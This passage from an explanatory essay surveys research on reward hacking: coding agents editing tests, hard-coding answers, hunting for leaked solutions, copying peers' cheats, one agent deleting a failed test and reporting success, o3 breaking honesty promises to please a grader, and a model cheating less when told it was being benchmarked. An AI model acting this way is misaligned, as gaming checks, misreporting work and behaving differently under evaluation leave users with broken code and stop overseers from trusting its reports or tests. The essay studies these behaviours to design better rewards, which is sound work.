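Faulty tests seem to make gaming more likely. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three agents 154 hard programming problems in a folder where they could read and edit the test files. On the 145 sound problems, no agent wrote the expected answers into its code more than 2.1 per cent of the time. On the other nine, whose tests rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules, the three agents did so 44, 33 and 22 per cent of the time. Nine problems is a tiny sample and the models are now old, but the difference makes sense, because when the tests reject an honest solution, gaming is the only way to earn the reward.

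Agents also look for the answers to problems they are supposed to solve. Gui built an environment from which the answers could not leak, but nearly every model tested still tried to find them, mostly on the hardest problems. The agents searched the project's history for the official fix, then the database behind that history, and then the rest of the computer for newer code or hidden tests. Gui argues that the models learned this habit from training environments that did leak answers. That is plausible, but observing models after training cannot confirm it.

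Agents can learn reward hacking from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Of the agents who saw a teammate's successful cheat, 94 per cent cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent of the agents who saw it still cheated. Rejecting a bad solution is therefore not enough to prevent cheating if other agents can still read it.

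How often agents game their scoring varies widely between models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports results from the safety company Gray Swan, which ran agents through 25 scenarios in 11 environments. GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the scoring 0.8 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 per cent. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2 per cent. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported the tests as converted. At a rate of 2 per cent, a company that runs 1,000 sessions a day could expect about 20 such cases among them.

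### Learned preference scores

No test can check whether a chatbot's answer is helpful, so developers base the score on people's judgments. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which one they will prefer. RL then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), resembles training a placer on a learned timing predictor, except that the labels are people's opinions.

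Gao and colleagues made the standard measurement of what goes wrong in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model as the true reward and trained smaller ones on its labels. As they optimised answers against a small model, the large model's score first rose, then levelled off and fell. When they picked the best of many answers, the true score followed

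$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's usual output, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and optimising beyond that point makes the answers worse. Larger reward models allowed more improvement before the decline.

Laidlaw and colleagues used the same kind of set-up for their language model, whose true score collapsed without a penalty. The usual KL penalty in RLHF prevented the collapse and gave a score of 16.81. Their own penalty, which grows much faster for answers the original model would hardly ever write, gave a slightly higher score of 16.94.

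Unlike a chip-placement agent, a language model may learn that something is grading it and try to satisfy that grader, whatever its users or developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because a model that aims to satisfy the grader behaves the same as one that aims to do the job whenever the grader rewards good work.

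Their method separates the two by changing what the model believes. They train two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set describes a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. The more the copies' behavior differs in line with what each grader is described as rewarding, the more reward-seeking the model is. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would work less well, because a capable model might suspect a test.

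The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run with no safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between finishing a task and keeping an explicit promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Later in RL | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the planted belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The late version already broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time before reading any documents, so the belief that completion was rewarded did not raise that rate. The belief that honesty was rewarded made it much more honest. On 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to follow the grader over users or developers also rose during training.

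The experiment is strong evidence that RL can produce reward-seeking, because it changes the belief and observes the result. It does not show how common reward-seeking is in released models, which also go through safety training. The graders also scored tasks with checkable results, so the study does not measure the effect of training on preference scores alone.

### The chip procedure applied to code

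A team training a coding agent can test its reward much as a team training a chip placer can. It first has to name the final outcome in terms specific enough to measure. "Good code" is too vague, so the team might use whether maintainers merge the change and do not have to revert it within six months, although checking for reverts takes time.

The team then needs many solutions to the same task, for the same reason that a placement test needs many layouts of the same circuit. The solutions should come from several models and different stages of training, and should include failures. Maintainers should review them without knowing where they came from. It also helps to include a few changes that the project merged long ago, because the share that reviewers now reject shows how noisy their judgement is.

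Designers have to measure how well a proxy agrees with the real goal among good solutions as well as across the whole set. Suppose 30 agents attempt one task, 18 pass the tests, and maintainers would merge 9 of those 18 and none of the rest. The correlation between passing and merging is 0.53, which seems useful, but every passing solution gets the same reward, so the reward doesn't separate the nine changes maintainers would merge from the nine they wouldn't. Training on this reward can teach an agent to write working code, but after that it can only teach the agent other ways to pass the tests.

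To find the faithful stage that takes the least effort to run, we need a table like Chen and Han's, with a row for each way of checking code: visible tests, hidden tests, a language model's review, and a maintainer's review. Published results suggest that the type of hidden test matters. Gabor and colleagues held back a random selection of each problem's ordinary tests and found that these added little to a language model's judgement. Some crude solutions passed both the visible and the held-back tests. The hidden tests in SpecBench exposed large differences because they checked how features interact, which the visible tests did not. Held-back tests of the same kind as the visible tests miss the same faults, just as the RUDY congestion estimate misses the same problems as HPWL.

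Requirements that a solution either meets or fails should become thresholds. In FrontierCode, a solution that fails any of the maintainers' essential requirements scores zero, and the rest of the score depends on quality. A limit on the number of changed lines, for instance, stops an agent from rewriting half the project, whereas a reward for every line saved would favour fixes that are too small. AlphaChip's proxy cost has no such threshold for congestion. If a threshold is wrong, however, every honest solution scores zero, and this situation provoked the most gaming in the experiment by Gabor and colleagues.

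Someone should also try to cheat the reward before training starts. FrontierCode tested its tasks with deliberately wrong code written to earn a passing score and with correct code written to be rejected by the grading. It also used four solutions of different quality to check that the scores separated them. Scores unrelated to quality would still put four solutions in the right order one time in 24, so this check is sensible for each task but weak by itself.

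The team has to repeat the whole test on the new policy's own solutions after training, and preferably at several points during it. If the test scores still rise while maintainers accept a smaller share of the solutions, an earlier version of the policy is better to keep.

### Where the comparison with chips breaks down

In chip placement, a computer can produce a reference result in a few hours. That result is calculated from models of how transistors and wires behave, so the manufactured chip can differ from it. Many of the San Diego results at 7 nm use an academic process model that no factory offers, so nobody could build those layouts to check them. But a company that manufactures its designs can measure the chips and correct its models.

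For code, the reference is a maintainer's decision, though it is slow and partly a matter of taste. For a chatbot's advice on a career or a political question, there may be no agreed result to compare with. Raters can prefer an answer because it is confident or flattering, and never learn that it was wrong. A larger reward model is a convenient substitute in experiments, but it may share the smaller one's mistakes. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train directly on their "true" reward for language models because they found that a policy could hack that as well. The procedure can therefore show that two scores conflict, but not that either reflects what people value.

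The possible actions also differ. A placement policy can choose only where to put each macro, so it can exploit errors in the congestion estimate but cannot change the code that computes the estimate. A coding agent with access to a computer may be able to edit the tests, search for the answers or misreport its work. Designers of a placement reward mostly need to consider what the formula leaves out, while designers of a coding agent's reward also have to protect the formula and test files from tampering and guard against false reports.

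A placement network also has no information about whether an engineer will later run the full flow on its layout, so its output is the same either way. Test results therefore apply to the layouts that nobody tests. They may not carry over in this way for language models, which can behave differently when they have information that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick and tentative experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs on a task that invited cheating. Adding one line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the rate to 7 per cent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, 57 per cent against 53.

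Repeating the test after training is therefore a weaker safeguard here than it is for chips. A low rate of gaming could mean that training removed the habit, or that the model recognised the test. More samples of the same test would measure the rate more precisely but would not show which explanation is right. Developers can vary what the model believes about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did, and compare test results with records of ordinary use, as Zhang did.
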